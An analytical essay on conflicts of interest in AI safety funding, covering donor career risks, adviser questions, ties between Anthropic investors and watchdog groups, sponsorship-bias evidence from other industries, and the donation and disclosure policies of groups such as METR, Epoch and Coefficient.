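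Neyman turned the question into a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a donor will want a government job, and *r* the good they would do in it as a share of the good of electing Bores. He assumed a 50% chance that a future administration would discriminate against donors, and a 20% chance that it would then reject a technical researcher because of a donation. He valued a habit of giving to the very best candidates at 0.2% of electing Bores. The donation is therefore worthwhile if:

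*p* × *r* × 10% < 0.2%

This means *p* × *r* must be below 2%. For a typical technical researcher, he put *p* at 5% to 10% and *r* at 1% to 3%, so the product is at most 0.3% and the researcher should give. He doubled the risk of rejection for people who work on AI policy, which lowers their limit to 1%.

The result for policy staff assumes that there will be later candidates as good as Bores. Neyman valued the $7,000 gift to Bores at 0.07% of electing him, and reached 0.2% by counting similar gifts in later years. For a policy researcher with a 30% chance of wanting a government job and an *r* of 2%, the product is 0.6%. This is below Neyman's limit, so the researcher should donate. If no later candidate is as good, the limit drops to 0.35% and the researcher should not donate.

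Commenters on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* disagreed about the risk. One argued that effective altruists are far too worried, because hardly anyone looks up other people's donations and J. D. Vance became vice-president after calling Donald Trump an idiot. Another called this "irresponsible advice" for anyone seriously considering government. They said government staff had told them the administration was checking for support of Democrats, and that they had themselves looked up people's donations out of interest. The first commenter then moderated the claim by "maybe 20%", but still thought people overestimate their chances of ever moving into government.

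The second commenter is right that people check donation records. Transformer searched the federal records and reported that Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had given more than $24,000. It is less certain that employers reject people for their donations, because the evidence is second-hand stories and nobody has counted the donors who got jobs. Donating probably does severe harm to the job prospects of a few would-be appointees and almost none to those of most engineers. People who can't tell which group they belong to have a reason to wait, since they can still give next year but can't remove a donation from the record.

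Some warnings apply to smaller groups. Neyman guessed that a green card holder who gives to Democrats has a 1% to 2% chance of being denied citizenship because of the gift, which would be a serious harm to that person. The career-costs post advises people who expect to take certain finance jobs within two years not to give, because rules against buying public contracts restrict their donations. Neyman also advised people in federal policy to consider waiting before they backed Wiener, who was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat before she had said whether she would retire. She announced her retirement about two weeks later, so those who waited avoided offending her and lost little by the delay.

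Publishing quickly made the warnings less complete. Neyman added a note to the Bores post after publication, saying he had only just learned of concerns about personal information in donation records. Readers who donated in the first hours had not seen that note.

### Questions to put to an adviser

In the United States, the rules for investment advisers don't apply to advice on where to donate, even if the adviser charges for it. Investment advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must put clients' interests first and disclose conflicts. Firms registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must also give clients a brochure covering fees, conflicts and disciplinary history. A donor can still ask an adviser for the same information.

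| Subject | Question | Nearest duty of a registered investment adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Record | What have you recommended, when, and what happened? | Keep written recommendations and present past advice fairly |
| Payment | Who pays you, and does it depend on what I give? | Disclose fees |
| Employer | Could your employer gain from this gift? | Disclose business ties that could bias the advice |
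| Investments | Do you own shares in AI companies? | Staff with access to clients' trades report their own holdings |
| Friendships | Do you know the candidate or the group's staff? | Disclose ties that could bias the advice |
| Rejections | What did you turn down, and why? | Have a reasonable basis for the advice |
| Change of mind | What would make you withdraw this advice? | Monitor the client's investments, if the relationship is continuing |

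An adviser's track record matters most and is the hardest information to get. Stein-Perlman says grantmakers generally don't observe how their grants performed, and that judging an old grant is often as hard as judging a new application. A donor can instead ask for an adviser's dated predictions, such as each candidate's chance of winning. These should include predictions for candidates who lost. If twenty advisers each backed five candidates with even chances, there is a 47% chance that at least one adviser would see all five win by luck.

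Payment seems to be less of a problem here than in finance. Neyman described his group's work as a spare-time project. Stein-Perlman reports giving $129,000, more than his whole income, to Bores, Wiener and related political causes. That is good evidence that he believes his own advice, but someone who has given so much may also find it hard to admit that he picked poorly.

Asking about investments isn't an accusation either. Many people in this field own AI shares through their jobs, and Stein-Perlman has argued that funders can raise more money for good causes by investing in AI. An adviser with a large holding might sincerely favour rules that protect its value. The answer is more useful if it includes roughly how much of the adviser's wealth is in AI.

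Advisers can hardly avoid being friends with some of the people they recommend, because they learn what they know from people they like. Donors therefore learn more by asking which candidates an adviser rejected than by asking about friendships. An adviser who can name three candidates they passed over, with a reason for each, has probably compared some options, while one who has turned nobody down may just be passing on a friend's request.

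A second opinion helps if it comes from outside the donor's own circle. *A Donor's Biggest Decision* argues that donors should leave most choices to professionals, or at least get a professional's feedback before making a large gift themselves. For a political gift, the best person to ask might be a campaign consultant in the same state with no interest in AI, who could say within an hour whether the candidate has a chance.

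Donors with less than $20,000 to give will rarely get a private list, so they have to rely on public posts. They can ask the same questions in the comments, where other prospective donors can read the answers.

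## Finding conflicts of interest

Advisers may forget a tie or think it too minor to mention, so donors should check advisers' disclosures against public records. It helps to list the donor, the adviser or grantmaker, the group that gets the money, and any company that the group's work could help or harm, since any two of them may have a tie. Finding a tie is a reason to look harder at a judgement, but it doesn't prove the judgement wrong.

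### Kinds of tie and where to look

| Tie | Example | Where to check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company shares | A grantmaker's main donor owns part of an AI company | Share prospectuses, private foundations' tax returns | Individuals' smaller holdings |
| Employment | An AI company's researcher advises a watchdog | Staff pages, career profiles, lists of directors in tax returns | Informal consulting |
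| Family and friendship | A funder's founder is married to a company's president | Disclosures on grant pages, news reports | Most friendships |
| Hopes of a grant or job | An evaluator's staff may want to work for the company later | Where the group's former staff went | What people hope for |
| Shared beliefs | Funder and company both expect very powerful AI soon | Essays and signed statements | Whether the belief came before the money |

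American tax returns are the most useful free record. A charity's Form 990 names its directors and the groups it gave to, but the public version usually leaves out its donors. To learn who funds a watchdog, a donor therefore has to search the returns of likely funders, for instance in ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. Private foundations must also list their investments. A gift made through a donor-advised fund normally can't be traced to the original donor, because the return names only the fund's sponsor. Returns also appear slowly, so a gift made in January 2025 might not show up until November 2026.

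Form 990 also lists the five contractors a group paid most, if they received more than $100,000 each. These payments can reveal a conflict within the group. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* describes one such case at a non-profit on the industry's side.

A company that lists its shares in the United States has to report the holdings of its directors and top executives, and of anyone who owns more than 5%. It must also report payments of over $120,000 to executives' close relatives. It doesn't have to report an early backer who owns 2%, although 2% of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion when it listed.

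Unlike the other ties, shared beliefs aren't a conflict of interest in the usual sense. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous does nothing wrong by funding groups that agree. But people with the same views tend to overlook the same mistakes, and outsiders often can't tell whether someone's belief or their interest came first.

### Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, were among Anthropic's first investors. Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) reprints part of a *New York Times* story about the investment. Moskovitz had also been a board observer at Anthropic, so he could attend board meetings but not vote. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake to a non-profit that their spokesman declined to name. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) valued the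 stake at $500 million and described the non-profit as a vehicle for reinvesting the returns.

The transfer removed most of the couple's personal financial interest, but the non-profit still gains when Anthropic's shares rise. If it later funds AI safety groups, their budgets will depend partly on the share price. If it funds only malaria treatment, the connection hardly matters. A donor can't tell which is true until the couple name the non-profit or its tax return identifies the shares.

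Anthropic's stock market filing can also help donors find conflicts of interest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the filing includes two irrevocable proxies that let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of two charities. Those charities have a financial interest in the company but no say in how it is run. A donor can look up the proxies to see which charities signed them.

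Moskovitz's public statements don't fit the idea that he is protecting an investment. "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing," he told the *Times* as the company went public. A slowdown would probably have lowered the value of the shares he had given away.

### Holden Karnofsky and the OpenAI grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient), which Holden Karnofsky co-founded, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. The grant began a partnership in which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, and he served until 2021.

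Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties on the page for its $30 million grant to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its leader, Karnofsky. He was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who did not yet work at OpenAI. The disclosure is a good model because it names people and relationships, but it could not show whether a stranger with the same proposal would have received the grant.

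The Amodeis left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Daniela Amodei is now its president. Her husband, Karnofsky, left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025. If the seven founders hold equal stakes, the value of their pledge implies that each owned about $20 billion of shares at the offer price and would keep about $4 billion after giving away 80%. Karnofsky's household therefore has a very large financial interest in the company even if his wife fulfils her pledge.

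Karnofsky no longer makes Coefficient's grants, but he built the organisation, and some of his former colleagues still work there. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants, but said that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence. That claim is too strong, because Coefficient could have a rule it hasn't published. A large donor can ask Coefficient whether staff with friends at Anthropic step aside from grants that affect the company.

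Karnofsky's work at Anthropic is also relevant to the choice of watchdogs. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reports that he led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities in its models. The policy recommends that outside bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic's employees mix socially with people in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do these reviews. A reviewer that owns no shares in Anthropic can therefore still depend on donors who do.

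### Jaan Tallinn and SaferAI

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he is also the primary funder of SaferAI, which ranks Anthropic first and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest, according to the article.

A donor looking into SaferAI would find that Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, pays for SaferAI's ratings of the company, and that an Anthropic employee advises on how to produce them. Both ties could bias the ratings in Anthropic's favour. SaferAI could replace the adviser in a week, but replacing Tallinn's money might take years.

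Tallinn's other grants suggest that he is not trying to protect his Anthropic shares. In 2025 his Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about five times as much for MIRI as for SaferAI, and the halt MIRI proposes would wipe out much of Anthropic's value. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also says that Tallinn is an observer on Anthropic's board, but this is unconfirmed.

### Errors in circulating accounts

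Posts and articles about this network often exaggerate real ties. In a post on X calling for a congressional investigation, Bass (2026) describes METR and other safety groups as parts of an "Anthropic Network". The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, says that groups "backed by Anthropic" have spent $6 billion in support of Democrats and left-wing causes. *Dustin Moskovitz*, a page on the machine-written Longterm Wiki, gets the details of the share transfer wrong.

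| Claim | Source | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares | Bass | Unconfirmed. The couple's spokesman would not name the non-profit that received them. |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Bass | METR takes no payment from AI companies. It does get free use of their models. |
| The couple moved a $500 million portion of their stake in November 2025 | Longterm Wiki | They moved the stake in early 2025. Fortune wrote about it in November. |
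| Coefficient has given $336 million to all causes since 2011 | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* | That is roughly its AI safety total since 2017. The total for all causes is several billion dollars. |
| The Anthropic founders' pledge, then worth $37.8 billion, is about seven times that $336 million | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* | It is more than 110 times as much. |
| Karnofsky, Moskovitz and Tuna founded Open Philanthropy in 2017 | Fortune | The name dates from 2014. Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation in 2017. |

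The Bull Moose figures don't support its claim. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a technology blog post, quotes a *New York Post* article that repeated them and calls the article deceptive. According to the *New York Post*, the network had spent $5.9 billion, of which $611 million, about a tenth, went to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations. Much of the rest paid for work such as preventing malaria and blindness, and most of the money came from Facebook shares, not Anthropic. The figure of 99.8% going to Democrats covers only gifts to candidates.

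Bass is wrong about the payroll but right that METR has indirect ties to Moskovitz's fortune. For example, Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million to METR's predecessor in 2022. A donor who dismisses the whole post because of its tone would miss these ties.

Readers can also confuse two $500 million stakes in Anthropic. One was FTX's, which it paid for before it collapsed. Its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 to repay customers, ending that tie between an AI safety donor and Anthropic.

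### Money linked to OpenAI and other companies

A fair search applies the same test to the other side. The largest known tie between OpenAI and Leading the Future is the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the network. OpenAI says it has no corporate affiliation with the network or its non-profit, Build American AI, and has not funded or supported either. The newsletter Obsolete disputes how separate they are.

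The Brockmans gave their own money to Leading the Future, so it is inaccurate to say that OpenAI paid for it. But Greg Brockman helps run OpenAI, which gains if the network succeeds. If Dario Amodei's $1 million gift to the rival network counts as Anthropic-linked, the Brockmans' gift should count as OpenAI-linked.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* acknowledges that Leading the Future discloses all its super PAC's donors. The donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway. Build American AI, a dark money group, almost certainly has other donors whose names are not public, and so does Public First Action, on the safety side.

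Knowing who the donors are doesn't show who received the money. Birnbaum (2026) reports on a complaint to the Federal Election Commission against the network's two party-specific super PACs, American Mission and Think Big. The Campaign Legal Center, an election law watchdog, accused them of sending over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. If the accusation is correct, a donor tracing Brockman's money could get only as far as the names of these companies.

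Journalism needs the same checks. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also pays the salaries of reporters at other newsrooms. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that NBC disclosed that the Future of Life Institute was one of Tarbell's funders. Tarbell replied that donors have no control over its fellows' stories and that it does not choose fellows for their ideology.

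On the other side, the *New York Post*'s owner, News Corp, signed a deal in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp also owns, put the deal's value at more than $250 million over five years. Neither tie shows that an editor changed a story. A reader who discounts Transformer's reporting on Coefficient should be equally careful with the *Post*'s reporting on OpenAI's critics.

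Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, responded to questions from Transformer by listing the outlet's funders and accusing them of "an ideological crusade". He was right about the funding, which Transformer publishes, but listing the funders did not answer the questions.

### Three ways that money can influence a group

Donors can change what a field says through pressure, selection or self-censorship. Each leaves different evidence.

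Pressure means that a donor asks for a change or threatens to stop giving. It can leave evidence such as emails, altered drafts or a grant that ends soon after a critical report. People usually imagine this when they hear that a company has bought its critics, and it is the easiest kind of influence to prove if it happened.

Donors can shift the balance of views in a field just by choosing which groups to fund, without any contact with them. Suppose there are twenty equally capable groups, ten that want to halt AI development and ten that want better safety tests. If donors fund two of the first ten and eight of the second, the surviving groups will favour testing by four to one. A politician who consults the field will then hear something close to a consensus, even though nobody has changed their mind. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare the groups that donors turned down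 with similar groups they funded.

Groups self-censor when they avoid a subject because they hope for money. This can begin before anyone has donated, so a group hoping for money from Anthropic's employees might already be softening its criticism, and a search for payments would not reveal it. Anonymous staff surveys would provide better evidence, as would comparing how a group wrote about Anthropic and OpenAI before and after the pledges became public.

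Some critics on the Effective Altruism Forum expect grantmakers to censor themselves too. A grantmaker with clients who work at Anthropic might stop recommending groups that want an AI pause, even to its other clients. The Anthropic clients could object that their own gifts free up money for those groups and so help pay for a campaign against their employer.

Hoping for a job at an AI company can create a conflict of interest, much as hoping for a grant can. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined. A young researcher at a watchdog might reasonably wonder whether a harsh report on Anthropic would hurt their chances of getting a job there later.

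### Evidence from other industries

Medicine has the best evidence on how sponsorship affects research findings. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that pools medical studies, covered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored research on drugs and devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 other studies reported that a drug worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

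The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard measures of quality. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias seems to come from subtler choices, such as which rival drug to test against and at what dose. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often.

Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-sponsored trials. Different companies' trials of the same two drugs therefore tended to reach opposite conclusions, which differences between the drugs cannot explain.

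The effect can be far larger when people interpret existing evidence, as watchdogs often do. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand and colleagues (2021) compared companies' charitable grants with comments that companies and non-profits sent to US regulators between 2003 and 2016. After a company's gift, a non-profit became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' did. Companies may partly have been choosing groups that already agreed with them, so this doesn't prove that the grants changed the non-profits' views.

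An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence of cause. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories to have auditors assigned to them and paid from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of these auditors' readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

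These results apply best to evaluators such as METR, whose access depends on the company they test, and less well to charities funded by Moskovitz or by Anthropic's staff. A drug company pays for a trial of its own product and often designs it, whereas Moskovitz has given up his Anthropic shares, gives through grantmakers, and says he wants the company to slow down. An Anthropic engineer who still holds shares falls somewhere between the two. The medical results therefore can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in AI, but they are a good reason to doubt that sincerity or sound methods are enough to prevent bias.

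### Whether the money favours groups that suit Anthropic

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. Transformer expects PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, another safety group, to get little of the money from Anthropic's shares, and more to go to groups whose evaluations or research fit Anthropic's approach.

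Crozier (2026), in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes almost the opposite complaint to Elmore's. Elmore says Anthropic's friends withhold money from the groups that warn most strongly about AI, while Crozier says Anthropic's allies fund the warnings. Both could be partly right if the money goes to groups that warn about AI without asking Anthropic to stop. But that theory would fit whether groups warned about AI or stayed quiet, so it needs more evidence than a list of connections.

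Defenders reply that the funders' beliefs came first. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research in August 2015, four months before OpenAI launched and more than five years before Anthropic did. That timing disproves the claim that Anthropic's money created the concern, but it doesn't show that the funders would still choose the same groups if none of their friends worked there.

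Elmore's explanation has another weakness. Michael Dickens found in 2025 that no grantmaker supported PauseAI US. Some of the funders that didn't support it have no known stake in Anthropic, so a dislike of protest or doubts about the group could explain the refusals equally well. But small funders often rely on the opinions of large ones, so their refusals are weaker evidence against Elmore's explanation than they seem.

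Some recipients have attacked Anthropic despite these ties. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly half of the Center for AI Safety's operating revenue in 2022 and 2023, but the Center signed a public statement against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day the company priced its shares. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses the company of a "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself. The timing suggests that the Center was not afraid of upsetting people friendly to Anthropic.

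However, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI for a token salary. That doesn't make the criticism wrong, but a donor who asks about SaferAI's Anthropic adviser should also ask about Hendrycks's role at xAI.

Employees also make donations that appear to go against their employers' interests. OpenAI's largest employee donors backed Alex Bores while Brockman was helping to pay for the campaign against him. Anthropic employees gave to Bores and Scott Wiener, who both wrote laws that bind Anthropic. Those gifts are weaker evidence of independence because the company endorsed one of the laws. Public examples of Anthropic employees funding groups that want to shut down the company's main work are harder to find.

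Karnofsky's case shows how hard it is to separate belief from interest. He has argued for getting companies to do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Critics call this motivated reasoning, but someone could hold the same view for good reasons, since companies are more likely to accept less disruptive measures. He has held senior positions on both sides of the relationship, and his household would lose billions if Anthropic had to stop, though even he may not know how much that affects him.

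The public evidence doesn't support the charge that Anthropic or its investors have bought the AI safety movement. It's much more likely that the donors are choosing groups they already agree with, as donors everywhere do, and many of these donors work at one company. Whether their shares or their convictions drive those choices matters for judging their character, but it matters less to a group that wants a halt to AI development and can't pay its staff.

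### Predictions for the next five years

A March 2026 forum essay, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises, argues that this process could weaken oversight without anyone intending it. People who care about AI safety join AI companies, grow rich, and fund the groups that are meant to check those companies. The essay's author offers three predictions for the following five years:

1. Money from Anthropic shares will grow to more than 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits.
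2. Groups that have called for binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
3. METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

The author would concede the argument if more than half the field's funding came from outside the industry and if safety groups' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

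The 40% prediction could easily come true. Five large funders expected to give about $1.5 billion to AI safety in 2026. If Anthropic money added $1 billion a year, it would make up 40% of the total. That $1 billion is a little over 1% of what Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match might be worth. But the percentage wouldn't show whether the money affected anyone's conclusions. The author would also have to decide whether to count grants from Moskovitz's former shares as Anthropic money.

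The prediction about binding limits is the best test of selection, but it needs a fixed list of groups so that critics can't leave out any that did well. Weak management could also explain slow growth, so each group needs a comparison group of similar size and quality. METR is a poor test case because it turns down money from AI companies' leaders and staff, so its budget could grow slowly even if no donor avoided it.

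Researchers could record the groups' budgets, policies and published criticisms of each AI company now, before most employees can donate. If groups that take Anthropic money later become gentler towards Anthropic but not towards OpenAI, and similar groups without such money show no such change, self-censorship or pressure would be a likely cause. If no group changes its tone but the harshest ones shrink, selection would be the better explanation.

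## Deciding what money to accept and what to disclose

An organisation that knows about a conflict of interest in its funding can refuse the money, limit it, or accept it and tell the public. Groups that work on AI have made very different choices, even when they do similar work.

### Rules on accepting money

METR has one of the strictest donation policies among evaluators. In an earlier fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR said it was open to gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Without the words "at the direction of", METR could still accept grants that employees recommended from donor-advised funds, because the funds' sponsors are legally the donors. Many Anthropic employees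 will give through such funds.

METR refuses money from people who work at the companies it tests, but not from everyone who owns part of them. It lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support, and that fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic. Gifts from AI companies' staff may also reach METR indirectly, because it accepts money from pooled funds.

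Apollo Research also tests unreleased models, but it charges the companies for its work. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says evaluators should earn a fair market price, as evaluators in more established industries do. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes people off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. This removes the most direct incentive to please a client, but a company that dislikes Apollo's findings can still hire someone else next time. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same problem when factories chose and paid them.

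The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it, has refused all corporate donations since it became independent in 2022. Epoch AI takes money from AI companies and names them, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism limits anonymous gifts.

| Organisation | Main limit | What it still accepts | What it publishes about its money |
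|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No payment from AI companies, no gifts from leading companies' employees | Gifts from foundations, other individuals and pooled funds; free use of companies' models | Names of many donors, without amounts |
| Apollo Research | No grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Market-rate fees from those companies | A summary of its conflict rules |
| AI Now Institute | No corporate donors | Foundation grants, mostly for general work | Names of current supporters |
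| Epoch AI | No ban on any type of donor | Gifts, and contracts with AI companies, investors and governments | Gifts of $70,000 or more, and most contracts above $30,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | No anonymous gifts above $10,000 | Grants from Coefficient and other AI safety funders | A list of funders |
| SaferAI | No published conflict policy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* | Money from Tallinn | No stated rule |
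| Public First Action | No published rule | Gifts of any size from unnamed donors | It declines to discuss donors |

Epoch AI's list is detailed enough to show its dependence on one funder. Since 2022 Coefficient has given about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the $50.1 million in gifts for which Epoch publishes amounts. But the page gives no amounts for contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, so a reader can't tell whether they pay for 2% of Epoch's work or 30%.

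Epoch disclosed one of these contracts late. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems for testing AI models. It did not say publicly that OpenAI had paid for it until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. Epoch apologised and said its contract had stopped it from naming OpenAI sooner. It now promises to disclose any research sponsorship from industry, so it has to reject secrecy clauses before it signs.

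Epoch also holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains will give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible way to hedge its budget, but it gives Epoch a stake in companies whose progress it measures. By contrast, Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* forbids staff to own individual shares in companies they cover or funds that specialise in AI. Epoch could publish the percentage of its portfolio held in these shares so that readers can judge for themselves.

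The right threshold for naming donors depends on a group's budget. Proof News, a non-profit newsroom, names everyone who gives $5,000 or more a year. Epoch's threshold is $70,000, which is a small share of its income, since it received $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. A watchdog with the same threshold and a budget of $200,000 could avoid naming a donor who paid for a third of its work.

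A group with no rule about which donors it accepts isn't necessarily taking money it shouldn't, since a very small group may never have received an awkward offer. But most Anthropic employees will be able to give from spring 2027, and it is easier to rule out a category of donors in advance than to refuse someone who has just offered $1 million.

### What Coefficient's staff must declare

Grantmakers need rules for their own staff as well. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of its internal rules, requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of ties that overlap with their work. The list covers:

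- family, romantic partners and close friends
- anyone who supports them financially
- former employers
- professional mentors and the people they mentor
- any other interest that could cause a conflict, including investments

Grant investigators must update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers review it with the organisation's leaders and recommend what to do about each conflict. The mildest step is to tell the people who approve the grant. Coefficient can also have an independent reviewer assess the group, or take the investigator off the grant. The choice depends on how close the tie is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether anyone else could do the work. The investigator must make sure their manager knows about the conflict whenever an investigation or renewal begins.

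So *Who Funds the Watchdogs* was wrong to say that no mechanism exists to stop ties to Anthropic from influencing Coefficient's grants. It is much harder to tell how well the mechanism works, because the lists are private and the summary gives no figures for how often investigators step aside. It is also unclear how the policy treats a tie to a company that isn't applying for a grant. For example, an investigator with a close friend at Anthropic might assess a watchdog that criticises Anthropic. The friend has no connection to the watchdog, so the investigator might have to declare the friendship only under the last item on the list. A large donor could ask Coefficient how it handles such cases.

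The investment rules have a similar gap. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, but the summary doesn't say that they must sell any they already own. It also doesn't mention the investments of the people whose money Coefficient distributes.

The policy now generally discourages staff from joining the boards of groups that Coefficient funds or might fund, and suggests that they attend as observers instead. The earlier summary from Open Philanthropy had no section on non-profit boards. Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, which came with the 2017 grant, would go against the current advice.

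Transformer's rules for its reporters are simpler. Reporters may not cover an AI company that employs their spouse, but Transformer says it won't disclose friendships. Leaving out friendships makes the rules easier to apply, because every reporter has friends, but it omits the most common tie in a field where people share houses and go to the same conferences.

### What each remedy costs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't remove the financial tie, and it loses much of its value if it comes late. In October 2025 NBC News reported on OpenAI's legal demands to its critics. The Tarbell Center had paid the reporter, and one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, NBC added a note about the funding only after OpenAI complained. OpenAI objected to the funding, not the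 facts in the article, so a sentence of disclosure in the original story would have left it with much less to complain about.

Recusal takes the biased person out of a decision, but it also takes out what that person knows. When Tani asked an expert on the ethics of non-profit journalism about Tarbell's arrangement, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved. Suppose a funder has three investigators who can judge AI evaluators, and each has a 40% chance of having a close friend at any given group. All three would have to step aside for about 6% of groups, and only one could work on the grant for another 29%. A funder can lose less knowledge by letting the investigator with the tie answer questions about the group while a colleague makes the decision.

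Refusing a donation is the clearest remedy for a conflict of interest, but often the most expensive. METR says it competes with AI companies for researchers and that fundraising limits its hiring. If an Anthropic employee whose pledges attract a three-for-one match offered METR $100,000, refusing would mean giving up $400,000. Refusal is probably still worth it for an organisation whose main product is its judgement of AI companies. A group that runs introductory courses on AI has less reason to refuse.

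A refusal also shows more about a group's principles when a lot of money is at stake. In September 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism returned $28,650 that it had raised through the funding platform Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of FTX. Tarbell had been trying to raise $6.4 million, so it gave up less than half a per cent of its target.

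A cap is a compromise. If a group gets *N* from other donors and limits AI-linked money to a share *c* of its income, the most it can take from AI-linked donors is:

*c* × *N* ÷ (1 − *c*)

Under a 20% cap on AI-linked funding, a group with a $4 million budget may take $800,000 from AI-linked donors and needs $3.2 million from other sources. To accept another $200,000 from AI-linked donors, it must first raise another $800,000 from other sources. If AI-linked donors offered $2 million in total, it would need $8 million from other sources before it could accept the full amount.

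A cap also makes losses worse. If one of the other donors withdraws $1 million, the group's other income falls to $2.2 million and it can keep only $550,000 of the AI-linked money, so its budget drops by $1.25 million. Measuring the share over three years instead of one would give the group time to find a replacement.

A group can choose a cap on AI-linked money by asking whether it could survive losing all of it at once. A group that spends $4 million a year and has six months of reserves holds $2 million, enough to replace $800,000 a year for two and a half years. Under METR's old limit of just under half, it could have taken almost $2 million a year from AI companies' staff, which its reserves would have replaced for only about a year.

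The group also has to decide who counts as AI-linked. A narrow definition covers current employees of AI companies, while a wider one adds former employees and investors with much of their wealth in AI shares. The wider definition might include Tallinn, which could immediately put a group that depends on the Survival and Flourishing Fund over its limit. Ten engineers at one company are also less independent of one another than ten unrelated donors, because a damaging report about the company could make all of them poorer.

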